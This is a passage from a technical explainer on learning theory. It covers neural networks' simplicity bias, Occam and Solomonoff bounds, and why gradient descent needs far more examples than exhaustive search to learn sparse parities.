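A bias towards simple functions may still be too weak to help, because there are far more complex functions. About 2^K functions have complexity K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and a network with random weights is about as likely to compute a function of complexity 20 as one of complexity 120. If the bias is slightly weaker, with each function's probability proportional to 2^(−0.8K), the total probability for complexity K grows as 2^(0.2K), and complexity 120 is about a million times as likely as complexity 20. Any given simple function is still more likely than any given complex one, but the network almost always computes a complex one.

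In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) test this by changing the strength of the bias, which they control through σ_w, the spread of the random starting weights. They again use seven-bit functions, with a ten-layer network and the tanh activation, which squeezes each unit's sum into the range from −1 to 1. When σ_w is small, the network is in an *ordered* regime, where similar inputs stay similar from layer to layer; when σ_w is large, it is in a *chaotic* regime, where small differences between inputs grow. Mingard and colleagues credit Greg Yang and Hadi Salman with finding that simplicity bias weakens in the chaotic regime.

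At σ_w = 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity, as the cancellation predicts. At σ_w = 8, nearly all draws gave complex functions. The simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but the average function's probability was 3 × 10^(−39), so each of the simplest would turn up only about once in 30 trillion draws.

Both networks were then trained on 64 of the 128 rows, from 1,000 random starts for each target. There are 2^64 ways to fill in the remaining rows, and a learner that picks one at random gets half of those rows right on average. Both networks did better than chance on simple targets, but the network with σ_w = 1 made far fewer errors. It usually settled on a function simpler than the target, while the network with σ_w = 8 usually settled on a more complex one. Both did badly on very complex targets.

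In a related test, Mingard and colleagues discarded every learned function whose complexity exceeded a ceiling. The learners typically couldn't fit the training data when the ceiling was below the target's complexity, and their errors were lowest when it equalled the target's complexity. Raising the ceiling further steadily increased the random learner's error, because each added bit of complexity doubles the number of wrong functions available. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed, since it rarely learned complex functions even when the ceiling allowed them.

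The prior also predicts what training will produce. A function that gives the wrong answer on a fraction ε of all inputs agrees with m random training examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. For each level of complexity K, the authors took the five functions closest to the target, averaged this quantity over them, and multiplied the result by the prior:

P(K | training data) ∝ P(K) × average of (1 − ε)^m.

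The first factor depends only on the network and the second only on the data. For three targets and several training set sizes, the result was close to the distribution of complexities that the trained networks reached, in both regimes.

This is the best evidence that the strength of the bias matters, because earlier studies had no good way to vary it. But the experiment doesn't isolate Kolmogorov complexity, because moving a network into the chaotic regime makes its output more sensitive to small changes in the input as well as changing its Lempel-Ziv complexity. A bias towards low-frequency functions would predict much the same results.

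The experiment also shows that the bias isn't the same for all networks. With ReLU units it barely depends on σ_w, whereas with tanh units the same change in σ_w ruins generalisation on simple targets. The general argument doesn't predict this difference, because the two networks have almost equally short descriptions and the bound doesn't distinguish between them. Mingard and colleagues use the bias towards simplicity to explain why networks with far more weights than examples generalise at all. They treat why some networks do better than others as a separate question, which they leave to more detailed theories. Their tanh results make this separation less clear, because a change in the starting weights was enough to turn a network that generalises well into one that mostly doesn't.

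The same trend appears in image recognition, with training sets of 1,000 handwritten digits and 5,000 photographs. Networks deeper in the chaotic regime made more errors, and versions of them with random weights produced more complex labellings. These systems are too large for the prediction formula, so the argument here is based on the similarity to the seven-bit results.

### Why would a bias towards simplicity suit real data?

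A bias towards simple functions is useful only if the functions that people want to learn are simple. Goldblum and colleagues make this precise with their bound on K(Y | X), in which the predictor's own length counts towards the description of the labels. If someone assigns a million labels by tossing a coin, the resulting sequence almost certainly has no description much shorter than a million bits. A predictor with a 10,000-bit description can therefore save at most about 10,000 bits, or 1%, in encoding the labels. No predictor can do much better than guessing on random labels unless its own description is about as long as the list of labels, which is the no-free-lunch theorem in terms of K.

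If a network with a short description predicts a large dataset well, the labels must have low complexity given the inputs, so the uniform distribution over all labellings used in Wolpert's theorem is a poor model of that dataset. Goldblum and colleagues found that networks designed for images could compress datasets from unrelated fields, which suggests that much real data shares some general kind of simplicity. They also report that language models, even untrained ones with random weights, give higher probability to sequences of low complexity. The measurements on Boolean functions showed a similar bias in a very different kind of network.

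Measures of simplicity other than Kolmogorov complexity could also explain this evidence. Data with low Kolmogorov complexity is usually smooth and regular in other ways too, and a network that favours low frequencies would also compress it.

### Small weights and short programs

A more recent argument links K to training instead of to the random starting weights. Many training methods use *weight decay*, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step and so favours solutions with a small weight norm (for example, the sum of the squared weights). Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that for one type of network the smallest norm that can compute a function f depends almost entirely on K(f). If every weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ, then

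smallest norm / δ^p ~ K(f) / log2 K(f),

where the norm is the sum of the weights' absolute values raised to the power p, and the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) goes to infinity.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. A network with w nonzero weights can be described by listing the position of each one, which takes about log2 w bits per weight, so K(f) is at most about w log2 w. To convert a program into a network, Musat stores the program in the pattern of zero and nonzero entries of a large weight matrix, then adds one circuit that reads the pattern and another that runs the program. The reading circuit grows with the length of the program, but more slowly than the number of nonzero entries in the matrix, so its size is negligible in the limit.

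The network must be able to run any program, which ordinary networks can't do, so Musat uses a looped transformer. It applies the same block of layers repeatedly and gains one position of working memory at each step. The weights must also have fixed precision, because a single weight with unlimited digits could store an entire program.

Convergence to the limit is also very slow. For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 weights of size δ, while the matrix in the proof uses about 375,000. The result describes infinitely long programs, so it implies nothing about the 30 bits that specify a six-bit parity.

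Even where the theorem applies, it concerns only the solution that minimises the training loss and the weight penalty together, with the penalty set to the right strength. Musat doesn't claim that gradient descent finds this solution. He also looked at whether random weights in his networks would favour short programs, as they seem to in ordinary networks, and his partial results are negative. As a network with independently drawn weights grows, its number of nonzero weights either increases without limit or stays finite. In the first case, networks with a small norm practically never occur. In the second, almost every network fails to produce any output. A link between small weights and short programs at the optimum therefore doesn't imply that random initial weights favour short programs.

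For networks without loops, Musat points to a 2025 result by Arthur Jacot that relates the smallest weight norm to the size of a circuit that approximates the function. This fits the examples of copying and palindromes, where a program can repeat one instruction but a circuit needs separate gates for each repetition. Six-bit parity has a short program and a circuit of only five gates, so neither result gives a reason to expect it to be hard to learn.

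## How many examples does sparse parity need in principle?

A learner with unlimited computing time can identify a parity of six bits among 100 from 37 random examples, with 99% confidence. Specifying the six positions takes 30.2 bits, so the number of examples needed is close to the length of the description in bits. The gap grows when the learner has limited time or memory, or when some labels are wrong.

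### Counting the surviving candidates

The ideal learner starts with all 1,192,052,400 sets of six positions and discards every set that gets a label wrong. Consider one wrong candidate. Its parity differs from the true parity exactly when an odd number of 1s fall on the positions that belong to only one of the two sets. On uniform inputs those bits are fair coin flips, so the two parities disagree with probability exactly 1/2. A wrong candidate therefore survives m examples with probability 2^(−m), and the expected number of wrong survivors is less than

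C(n, k) × 2^(−m).

This is about 1.1 after 30 examples and 0.0087 after 37. The chance that at least one wrong candidate survives can't exceed the expected number of survivors, so 37 examples give more than 99% confidence. For a failure probability of δ, the general formula is

m = log2 C(n, k) + log2(1/δ), rounded up.

The first term is also the typical value of K(f_S), given n and k. With n = 200, the formula gives 43 examples. Doubling n adds six examples to the requirement and six bits to the description.

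No learner can do much better, because a label carries at most one bit. For any given inputs, m labels can form only 2^m sequences, and the learner gives one answer for each, so it can be right for at most 2^m of the candidates. For a randomly chosen S, the learner's probability of success is below 0.1% after 20 examples and at most 90% after 30. Reaching 99% takes at least 31. Barak and colleagues give the general statistical limit as on the order of log C(n, k), or about k log n.

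Asking for less accuracy doesn't make the task easier, because every wrong parity is right on exactly half of the inputs. Kol, Raz and Tal (2016), in *Time-Space Hardness of Learning Sparse Parities*, point out that once a learner with unlimited computing power has found a good approximation, it can output the parity itself, because only one parity is close to that approximation.

Description length and sample complexity differ for some classes of functions. One example is the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one of the 2^100 inputs and 0 on the rest. A typical function in this class takes about 100 bits to describe. A learner that always answers 0 is almost perfectly accurate without seeing any examples, but finding the special input would take around 2^100 random examples. Almost every label is 0, so it carries practically no information. A parity label is much more informative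 because it is close to a fair coin flip until few candidates remain.

The count also depends on which candidates the learner considers. The set of positions 1 to 6 has a much shorter description than a typical set, but a learner that treats all sets alike still needs about 37 examples to be sure of it. A learner that preferred short programs could settle on it sooner.

### The Occam bound

A version of the counting argument covers all programs at once. Suppose that the learner fixes the reference machine before it sees any data, again one on which no program is the beginning of another. If a function h has an error above ε, it fits m random examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). Now choose a separate ε for each function so that e^(−εm) equals δ × 2^(−K(h)). The terms 2^(−K(h)) add up to at most 1 over all functions, so the chance that any function with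 an error above its own ε fits the data is at most δ. Solving for ε gives the *Occam bound*: with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every function that fits all m examples has

error ≤ (K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

For a 30.2-bit parity and δ = 1%, the right-hand side falls below 1/2 at 52 examples. Since a wrong parity has an error of exactly 1/2, a parity that fits 52 examples is the right one with probability at least 99%. The direct count gave only 37 because it used the true probability that a wrong parity fits m examples, 2^(−m), which is smaller than the e^(−m/2) used here.

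The 30.2 bits do not include the fixed part of the program. If that part takes 500 bits on the chosen machine, the bound requires 745 examples instead of 52. The constant in the invariance theorem, which is negligible for very long descriptions, would account for most of the examples here.

Blumer and colleagues showed in *Occam's razor* (1987) that any polynomial-time method of finding a nearly shortest hypothesis that fits the observations yields a polynomial-time learner. Li, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, restate this theorem in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, so that a wasteful notation no longer inflates the number of examples required. They also count only the information in the learner's answer that the true function doesn't already contain. One application is reconstructing a DNA sequence of three billion letters from fragments of 500 letters. A standard method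 of merging fragments may return a string twice as long as necessary, but that string consists largely of pieces of the true sequence, so their bound requires only about a seventh as many fragments as the older one.

The Occam bound assumes that the labels are correct and that the examples are drawn independently from the distribution on which the learner will be tested. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* lists the same conditions. The bound uses shortness only to limit the number of candidates. Any list of a billion functions, even random truth tables, would get the same guarantee if the learner fixed it in advance. The online note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) disputes the common view that results of this kind prove Occam's razor. The proof shows that a short program that fits a lot of data probably didn't do so by luck, but it doesn't show that short programs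 are more likely to be true.

Finding that program is a separate problem. No algorithm can find the shortest program for every set of examples, because K is uncomputable. Restricting the search to sparse parities makes it computable, but still hard. When the examples are arbitrary rather than random, *On the hardness of learning sparse parities* (2015) shows that learning a k-sparse parity is W[1]-hard. This is strong evidence against any algorithm whose running time is a fixed power of n times a factor that depends only on k. The result holds even if the learner can output any function of k bits and only has to beat 50% accuracy by some fixed margin.

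### Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors

Suppose instead that the learner has to predict each label before seeing it. Klivans and Servedio's *Toward Attribute Efficient Learning Algorithms* describes the *halving algorithm*, which predicts by majority vote among the candidates consistent with the labels seen so far. Every mistake eliminates at least half of those candidates, so a learner starting with 1.19 billion parities makes at most 30 mistakes on any sequence of inputs, however long.

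Ray Solomonoff's method from the 1960s extends the vote to all programs and gives a program of l bits a weight of 2^(−l). Suppose a k-bit program generates the sequence, and let p_t be the probability that the weighted vote assigns to the bit that actually comes at step t. The k-bit program alone contributes 2^(−k), so the product of all the p_t can't fall below that. Taking logarithms, the sum of −ln p_t is at most k ln 2. Since 1 − p is never more than −ln p, the total error satisfies

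Σ (1 − p_t) ≤ k ln 2 + constant.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) state the bound in this form in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*. If the predictor combines only the 1.19 billion parities, with equal weights and with the inputs given, the same argument limits the total error to 20.9, even over a million labels. On random inputs, the total error would be around 15, because the first 30 or so predictions are each close to a coin flip and the later ones are nearly certain.

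The full method has to predict the inputs as well as the labels, and a sequence of random inputs has no short program. Solomonoff proved a second bound for this case. If k is the length of a program that computes the probabilities of the sequence, the expected total of squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities is at most k ln 2 / 2, plus a constant. For our parity, the bound is about 10.5 plus a constant, because coin flips have a very simple distribution.

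Most real inputs don't come from a simple distribution. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films. The rule should be easy to learn, but any realistic distribution over films is probably very complex, and its complexity counts towards k. They prove a bound that doesn't depend on the complexity of the inputs. If a k-bit program computes the labels within a fixed time limit, the sum of the squared errors on the labels is at most of the order of k³(log k)⁴. The plain sum of errors has no fixed limit, even when the correct label is always 0, though a modified version of Solomonoff's weights removes this problem.

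None of this gives a method that anyone could run, because the result of the weighted vote, like K, is uncomputable.

### Search and elimination

Exhaustive search is practical for a parity of six bits out of 100. A wrong candidate fails after two examples on average, so checking all of them takes about 2.4 billion tests. But the work grows as n^k. A parity of 20 bits out of 1,000 needs only 145 examples, yet there are 3.4 × 10^41 candidates to check.

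A faster search splits the six positions into two groups of three. There are only 161,700 sets of three positions. The learner computes the parity of each set on all 37 examples and stores the results as a 37-bit string. Two groups together explain the data only if their strings add up, bit by bit modulo 2, to the string of labels. So for each string, the learner can compute the string that would complete it and look that up. This takes about n^(k/2) steps and uses the same 37 examples. *On learning k-parities with and without noise* (2015) uses C(n, k/2), the number of half-sized sets, as the running time to improve on.

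*Gaussian elimination*, the standard way to solve linear equations, is far faster. Let a_i be 1 if position i is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Each example then gives an equation modulo 2: the a_i at the positions where the input has a 1 must add up to the label. Here are four examples of a parity on four bits:

| Input | Label | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | a1 + a2 = 1 |
| 0110 | 1 | a2 + a3 = 1 |
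| 1110 | 1 | a1 + a2 + a3 = 1 |
| 1101 | 0 | a1 + a2 + a4 = 0 |

Because 1 + 1 = 0 modulo 2, adding the first equation to the third cancels a1 and a2 and leaves a3 = 0. The second equation then gives a2 = 1, the first gives a1 = 0, and the fourth gives a4 = 1, so the relevant positions are 2 and 4. If we had known in advance that exactly two positions matter, the first three examples would have been enough, because they rule out the other five pairs.

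Elimination doesn't use sparsity, so its candidates are all 2^100 parities on 100 bits. By the same counting argument, with 2^100 in place of 1.19 billion, the expected number of wrong survivors is below 1/128 after 107 examples, which gives 99% confidence. Elimination takes roughly n³ single-bit operations, or about a million here. For the parity of 20 bits among 1,000, it needs 1,007 examples instead of 145 but finishes almost immediately.

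Klivans and Servedio found a compromise between search and elimination. Their algorithm picks about n^(1−1/k) positions at random, assumes the others are irrelevant, and tries to solve the equations for the positions it picked. If it has left out a relevant position, the equations usually have no solution, and it picks again. About one attempt in n includes all k relevant positions, so the total time is polynomial. The algorithm needs on the order of n^(1−1/k) log n examples.

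With n = 100 and k = 6, this means keeping 46 positions, and one attempt in 127 keeps all six relevant ones. By direct counting, 700 attempts with 63 examples succeed with 99% probability. Keeping fewer positions saves examples but requires more attempts:

| Method, for n = 100 and k = 6 | Examples | Work | Tolerates wrong labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 37 | 1.19 billion candidates | Yes, with more examples |
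| Search by halves | 37 | 161,700 half-sized sets | No |
| Elimination on 20 random positions | 45 | 170,000 attempts | No |
| Elimination on 46 random positions | 63 | 700 attempts | No |
| Elimination on all positions | 107 | 1 attempt | No |

Avrim Blum asked whether a learner could use a number of examples polynomial in k and log n and also run in time polynomial in n. For a fixed k, such as six, exhaustive search meets both requirements, because n^6 is polynomial in n. The question concerns values of k that grow with n, and *On learning k-parities with and without noise* still lists it as open.

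### Wrong labels

Suppose each label is wrong with probability 10%, independently of the others. The true parity agrees with about 90% of the labels and each wrong parity with about half, so exhaustive search can pick the candidate with the most agreements. The probability that a particular wrong candidate does at least as well as the true one is at most (1/2 + √(0.1 × 0.9))^m = 0.8^m. Multiplying this bound by the 1.19 billion candidates shows that 115 examples are enough for 99% confidence. The noise therefore raises the statistical sample complexity only by a factor of about three.

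Elimination suffers much more, because it adds equations together and every addition accumulates errors. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman show in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that if each label is wrong with probability η, the sum of s labels is correct with probability

1/2 + (1 − 2η)^s / 2.

With η = 10%, a sum of two labels is correct 82% of the time. Isolating one unknown among 100 typically takes a sum of about 50 equations, which is correct with probability 0.500007. Telling this apart from a coin flip would take billions of independent sums.

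At n = 100 a learner can still get around the problem by picking 100 examples at random, solving the equations, testing the answer on other examples, and trying again if the answer fails. All 100 labels are correct with probability 0.9^100, or about one in 38,000, and 100 random equations have a unique solution only 29% of the time. The learner therefore needs about 130,000 attempts, which is easily manageable. At n = 1,000 the chance that all the labels are correct drops below one in 10^45. *On learning k-parities with and without noise* presents a related method for low error rates, in which the learner guesses which labels are wrong and corrects them before running an algorithm for clean data.

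The algorithm of Blum, Kalai and Wasserman reduces the number of equations in each sum by drawing far more examples. It divides the input into blocks and looks for examples that match on the first block. Adding two of these turns the block into zeros. It then repeats this on the next block, using the new sums. With 100 bits in four blocks of 25, three rounds clear 75 positions and leave sums of only eight labels, which are correct 58% of the time. But two random examples match on a 25-bit block only one time in 34 million, so the learner needs tens of millions of examples or more. With the best choice of block size, both the number of examples and the running time are 2^(O(n/log n)). *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) still starts from this algorithm.

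*Finding Skewed Subcubes Under a Distribution* (2019) cites a 2015 algorithm by Gregory Valiant as the best available for sparse parities with wrong labels. It runs in time about n^(0.8k), and the paper conjectures that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to a vanishing fraction of k. *Algorithms for Sparse LPN and LSPN Against Low-noise* (2024) describes a variant that needs only k examples, up to logarithmic factors. It runs in time about (n/k)^(ωk/3), where ω is the exponent of the fastest matrix multiplication, currently about 2.37, so the exponent is about 0.79k, the same as in a 2018 algorithm by Matti Karppa and colleagues.

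Even with these improvements, according to *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024), nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for noisy k-sparse parity for any k that grows with n, or proved that none exists. Nor has anyone found or ruled out an algorithm for general noisy parity that is substantially faster than 2^(n/log n). Barak and colleagues report a widespread belief that noisy sparse parity takes n^(Ω(k)) steps even when very few labels are wrong, and several encryption schemes depend on this difficulty. The belief concerns only computing time, since the examples contain enough information for exhaustive search to find the parity.

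### Limited memory

Elimination also has to store its equations. *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016) proves that a learner that sees each example only once needs exponentially many examples to learn general parities if it has less than n²/25 bits of memory, even with unlimited computation. For n = 1,000, this threshold is 40,000 bits, or five kilobytes. A careful version of elimination needs about n²/4 bits, so the threshold can't be raised by more than a constant factor.

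The proof is easiest to follow for a learner whose memory holds a set of equations. The learner can reach a particular memory state that fixes a fifth of the unknowns only by seeing many examples that happen to fit that state, and each of them is exponentially unlikely. The probability of reaching the state is around 2^(−cn²) for some constant c. The learner therefore needs about 2^(cn²) such states to have a good chance of reaching any of them, and distinguishing that many states takes about cn² bits of memory. The harder part of Raz's proof shows that other ways of using memory can't do much better.

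Wrong labels raise the memory requirement. Garg, Kothari and colleagues show that if each label is correct with probability 1/2 + ε, the learner needs either memory of order n²/ε or exponentially many examples.

Kol and colleagues extend Raz's result to sparse parities, showing that a learner needs either memory of order nk or at least 2^(Ω(k)) examples. If k grows faster than log n / log log n, they show that every learner needs either more than linear memory or more than polynomially many examples. For a fixed k of six, the bounds are of no practical use, and a learner can use very little memory if it has enough examples. It can test one candidate at a time on fresh examples and move to the next when one fails. Apart from working space, it stores only the current candidate's number and how many tests that candidate has passed, which takes about 40 bits. This learner needs about 1.2 billion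 examples on average, whereas an exhaustive search can use 37 stored examples, which take up 3,737 bits.

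## Why does gradient descent need so many more examples?

Exhaustive search can test every candidate set on the same 37 stored examples. Gradient descent instead moves each weight according to an average over a batch of examples. For a sparse parity, the part of that average that depends on the relevant positions is tiny, about 0.00001 for a simple neuron with about 100 inputs, six of them relevant. Distinguishing a number that small from random error takes billions of examples.

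### No credit for a nearly right guess

Suppose a learner has found five of the six relevant positions and has the sixth wrong. For many rules, this guess would be right on most inputs, and the learner could improve it by swapping one position at a time and keeping every swap that raised accuracy. This doesn't work for a parity, because every wrong guess is right on exactly half of the inputs, however many of its positions are correct.

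When two functions output only +1 or -1, their *correlation* is the average of their product over all inputs. Two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so their correlation is 0, which makes them *orthogonal*. As Barak and colleagues point out, a learner that guesses a set of positions gets no feedback on which ones are correct unless all of them are.

The output of a network with random weights, however, is a weighted sum of a great many parities rather than a single parity. The target is usually one of them, but its weight is very small, so gradient descent has only this slight overlap to learn from.

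### The signal in one neuron

Barak and colleagues show how the overlap can reveal the relevant positions, using one ReLU neuron whose weights all start at 1. Call the neuron active when the sum of its inputs z_1 to z_n is positive, since its output is otherwise 0. If y is the label and the loss is −y times the output, a step of gradient descent raises weight i in proportion to

g_i = average of y × z_i × (1 if the neuron is active, 0 if not).

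Take five inputs and let bits 1 and 2 be the relevant ones, so that y = z_1 z_2. The neuron is active on the 16 of the 32 inputs that contain at least three +1s. For weight 1, y × z_1 is just z_2, because z_1 appears twice and its square is always 1. If z_2 is +1, at least two of the other four bits must be +1 to make the neuron active, which can happen in 11 ways. If z_2 is −1, at least three must be, which can happen in 5 ways. For weight 3, y × z_3 is a product of three bits, and the same kind of counting gives a different answer:

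| Weight | y × z_i | Active inputs where this is +1 | Active inputs where this is −1 | g_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z_2 | 11 | 5 | 6/32 = 3/16 |
| 2 | z_1 | 11 | 5 | 6/32 = 3/16 |
| 3, 4 or 5 | z_1 z_2 z_i | 7 | 9 | −2/32 = −1/16 |

One step therefore raises the two relevant weights and lowers the other three. A single neuron of this kind can't compute the parity, but we can read S from its weights after the step.

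In general, multiplying y by a relevant bit leaves a product of k − 1 bits, and multiplying it by an irrelevant bit gives a product of k + 1 bits. So g_i is the correlation between such a product and the statement "most of the inputs are +1". For odd n and even k, with N = (n − 1)/2, the classical formula for the majority function gives the size of g_i for a relevant bit as

|g_i| = [C(N, (k−2)/2) / C(2N, k−2)] × [C(2N, N) / 2^n].

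For an irrelevant bit, k + 2 replaces k. With n = 5 and k = 2, the first bracket is 1 and the second is 6/32, as in the table. When k is fixed and n grows, the first bracket shrinks like n^(−(k−2)/2) and the second like n^(−1/2), so the signal shrinks like n^(−(k−1)/2). The value for irrelevant bits is smaller by a factor of about n, so the gap between it and the signal shrinks at the same rate as the signal.

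Training has to estimate these averages from examples. Each example contributes +1, 0 or −1, and the average over m examples has a typical random error of √(1/(2m)). That error equals the signal when m = 1/(2g²), which grows like n^(k−1). The figures below are for n = 101, because an odd number of inputs avoids ties:

| k | g_i, relevant bits | g_i, other bits | Examples at which the random error equals the signal | Examples needed in principle (99% confidence) |
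|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.040 | −0.00040 | 316 | 19 |
| 4 | −0.00040 | 0.000012 | 3.1 million | 29 |
| 6 | 0.000012 | −0.00000065 | 3.2 billion | 37 |

With 3.2 billion examples and k = 6, many irrelevant weights would still move further than some of the relevant ones. Picking out the right six with 99% confidence takes around 100 billion examples. The rule n^(k−1) gives ten billion for n = 100, which is about as close as we can expect because the rule omits constants. The examples contain as much information about S as they did for exhaustive search, but averaging them discards almost all of it.

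The calculation fails for odd k above 1, where g_i is zero for every bit. Flipping all the inputs reverses their majority but doesn't change a product of an even number of bits, so the two are uncorrelated. Barak and colleagues therefore prove their theorem only for even k. A neuron with a nonzero threshold doesn't have this problem, and in their experiments ordinary networks also learned parities of three bits.

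### A bound from orthogonality

The all-ones neuron might just be a poor way to get information from the data. Michael Kearns's *statistical query* (SQ) model lets us ask how much better any other average could do. An SQ learner chooses a function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 and receives the average of q over all inputs, with an error of up to τ. It never sees individual examples.

Because y is either +1 or −1, we can write any such query as q = a(x) + y × b(x), where b also stays between −1 and 1. The average of a(x) doesn't depend on S, so whatever the learner finds out about S comes from the second term, the correlation c_S between b and χ_S. Now orthogonality comes in. The parities behave like perpendicular directions of length 1, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squares of a function's components along perpendicular directions can't add up to more than its squared length:

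sum of c_S² over all S ≤ average of b² ≤ 1.

If more than 1/τ² parities had a correlation above τ in size, the sum would exceed 1. A query can therefore separate at most 1/τ² parities from zero. For every other parity, the average of a(x) alone is an acceptable answer, and it is the answer the learner would have got if coin flips had produced the labels. Choosing later queries in the light of earlier answers doesn't help, since those answers contained nothing about S. After Q queries at most Q/τ² parities have shown any trace of themselves, so a learner that has to succeed on all of them needs about

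Q ≥ C(n, k) × τ².

With n = 100, k = 6 and precision τ = 0.01, each query can test at most 10,000 of the 1.19 billion parities, so the learner needs about 119,000 queries. Estimating each query's average to that precision takes roughly 10,000 examples. With τ = 0.1, each average needs only a hundred examples, but the learner needs 11.9 million queries. The bound limits queries and precision together, not the number of examples on its own. Exhaustive search satisfies it with very few examples because it makes a separate low-precision query for every candidate and reuses the same data.

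To apply this to training, Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Deep Feature Learning*, treat each coordinate of the gradient as a query. A network with r weights makes r queries per step and rT queries in T steps. They prove that if

rT / (τ²δ) ≤ C(n, k) / 2,

then there is a k-sparse parity for which, with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the starting weights, the first T steps are statistically independent of the target. Training has then made no progress at all, visible or hidden.

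The proof lets an adversary erase the signal by adding an error of up to τ to every coordinate of every gradient. The proof also requires batches large enough to bring each average within τ/2 of its true value, which takes about 1/τ² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The network's output must not change too fast with any weight, and the loss must have a suitable form, such as squared error. Real sampling error isn't adversarial, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover ordinary training, where batches can be small and the only other error comes from rounding.

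It also guarantees only that some parity is hard. This is a minor restriction for a network initialized with ordinary random weights. Abbe and Sandon (2020) observe in *On the universality of deep learning* that such an initialization treats all input positions alike, so failure on a randomly chosen S implies failure on any particular typical S.

The bound is numerically weak. For a network with 100 hidden units and 10,000 first-layer weights, taking a single step with δ = 1/2, the inequality rules out learning our six-bit parity only when the batch is smaller than about 30,000 examples, whereas the all-ones neuron needs billions of examples. The bound counts the 10,000 weights as 10,000 well-chosen queries, but similar neurons have similar gradients, so their queries are largely redundant.

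Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, try to correct for this repetition. They replace the neuron count with a two-layer network's *effective width*, the number of dimensions needed to approximate all its neurons' outputs to a given accuracy. A thousand near-copies of one neuron have an effective width of about 1. By their analysis, effective width times the number of fresh examples has to reach about n^(k−1) before the gradient reveals a sparse parity. For a narrow network, this requirement would be the same as in the one-neuron calculation.

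For part of this result, Singh and colleagues assume that precision keeps improving with the number of examples even while the weights are changing, and that neurons which differ only in the signs of their weights contribute nothing extra. Without the second assumption, the bound they can prove is weaker by a factor of n. Their experiments used k = 3 and between 5 and 11 inputs, and the width summed over all training steps grew roughly as n², as predicted. With 11 inputs there are only 165 candidate sets, so this is weak evidence of how this sum grows at n = 100.

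### Reaching n^(k−1) examples

Barak and colleagues extended the one-neuron calculation to a whole network. They proved that for even k, a two-layer ReLU network whose width depends only on k and the target error learns any k-sparse parity in a number of steps proportional to n, with about n^k examples per batch. The total is about n^(k+1) examples, or 10^14 for n = 100 and k = 6. They note that at this batch size the right positions already emerge in the first step.

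*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, by Kou and colleagues, reduces the total to about n^(k−1) by changing the units and the update rule. Each hidden unit raises its weighted sum to the power k. The update rule is a version of *sign SGD*, which moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction its gradient indicates. In this version, a weight doesn't move if its gradient is below a threshold. The method also uses weight decay.

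With these units, the expected gradient on an irrelevant weight is exactly zero, so weight decay removes it. The expected gradient on a relevant weight is proportional to the product of the neuron's other k − 1 relevant weights. In about half of the neurons, it points away from zero and exactly offsets the decay, so the relevant weights keep their starting values of +1 or −1. In the other half, it points towards zero, and all the neuron's weights shrink towards zero. After on the order of k log n steps, the surviving neurons depend almost entirely on the k relevant bits, and their sum has the sign of the parity. The batch only has to be large enough to get the gradient signs right. The ratio of signal to random error is again about n^(−(k−1)/2), so the batch needs about n^(k−1) examples.

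The SQ bound for this problem, usually given as n^k, counts queries, so a method that needs only n^(k−1) examples is consistent with it. Kou and colleagues count one query per weight per example. A neuron has n weights, so n^(k−1) examples amount to n^k queries per neuron. The inequality of Edelman and colleagues gives the same result. If 1/τ² is the batch size, then rT/τ² is the number of weights times the total number of examples. This product has to reach about n^k. A network with a fixed number of neurons has a number of weights proportional to n, so it needs about n^(k−1) examples.

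The ten billion figure is only a guide to scale for the running example. The theorem requires a minimum input length that rises with k. For six relevant bits, a 10% error and a 10% chance of failure, this minimum is about 180 bits even if we set the unspecified constants to 1. At that length, the logarithmic factors omitted from n^(k−1) multiply the required batch size by several billion. The direct calculation for the all-ones neuron probably gives a better idea of how many examples gradient descent needs.

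### Sudden drops and hidden progress

Standard networks do learn sparse parities in experiments. Barak and colleagues tested fifteen configurations with n = 10, 20 and 30 and k = 2, 3 and 4. The configurations included two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units, single neurons with a zigzag or sine-shaped response, and *PolyNets*, which multiply k weighted sums together. The team varied the starting weights, the loss function and the batch size, from 1 to 1,024 fresh examples.

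For every combination, at least one of four step sizes led to perfect accuracy on 8,192 test inputs in at least 5 of 25 attempts. No combination needed more than 100,000 steps. Transformers and networks with the minimum number of hidden units also succeeded, but only with batches of 16 or more. The number of steps grew roughly as a power of n, with an exponent proportional to k.

The experiments don't determine that exponent well. The power law got worse on larger inputs. The largest case in the main set, n = 30 and k = 4, has only 27,405 candidate sets, and a random search could try that many in 100,000 steps, so success alone doesn't show that the networks were following a signal in the gradient.

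Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the idea that training works by random search. Some random searches succeed almost at once, but none of a million training runs did. Runs with the same starting weights and different examples took similar amounts of time, so training time depended mostly on the starting weights. Widening the network, which would speed up a random search in proportion to the width, stopped helping beyond a certain point.

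In nearly all the networks, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell abruptly. The exceptions were networks with 100 or 1,000 polynomial units, whose error declined steadily from the beginning.

A simplified PolyNet shows how steady progress can produce such a drop. Divide the input into k blocks with one relevant bit in each, and let the network multiply one weighted sum per block. The expected gradient on a relevant weight is then the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights, and the expected gradient on every irrelevant weight is zero. If all the relevant weights start at 1 and equal w at time t, they grow at the rate

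dw/dt = w^(k−1).

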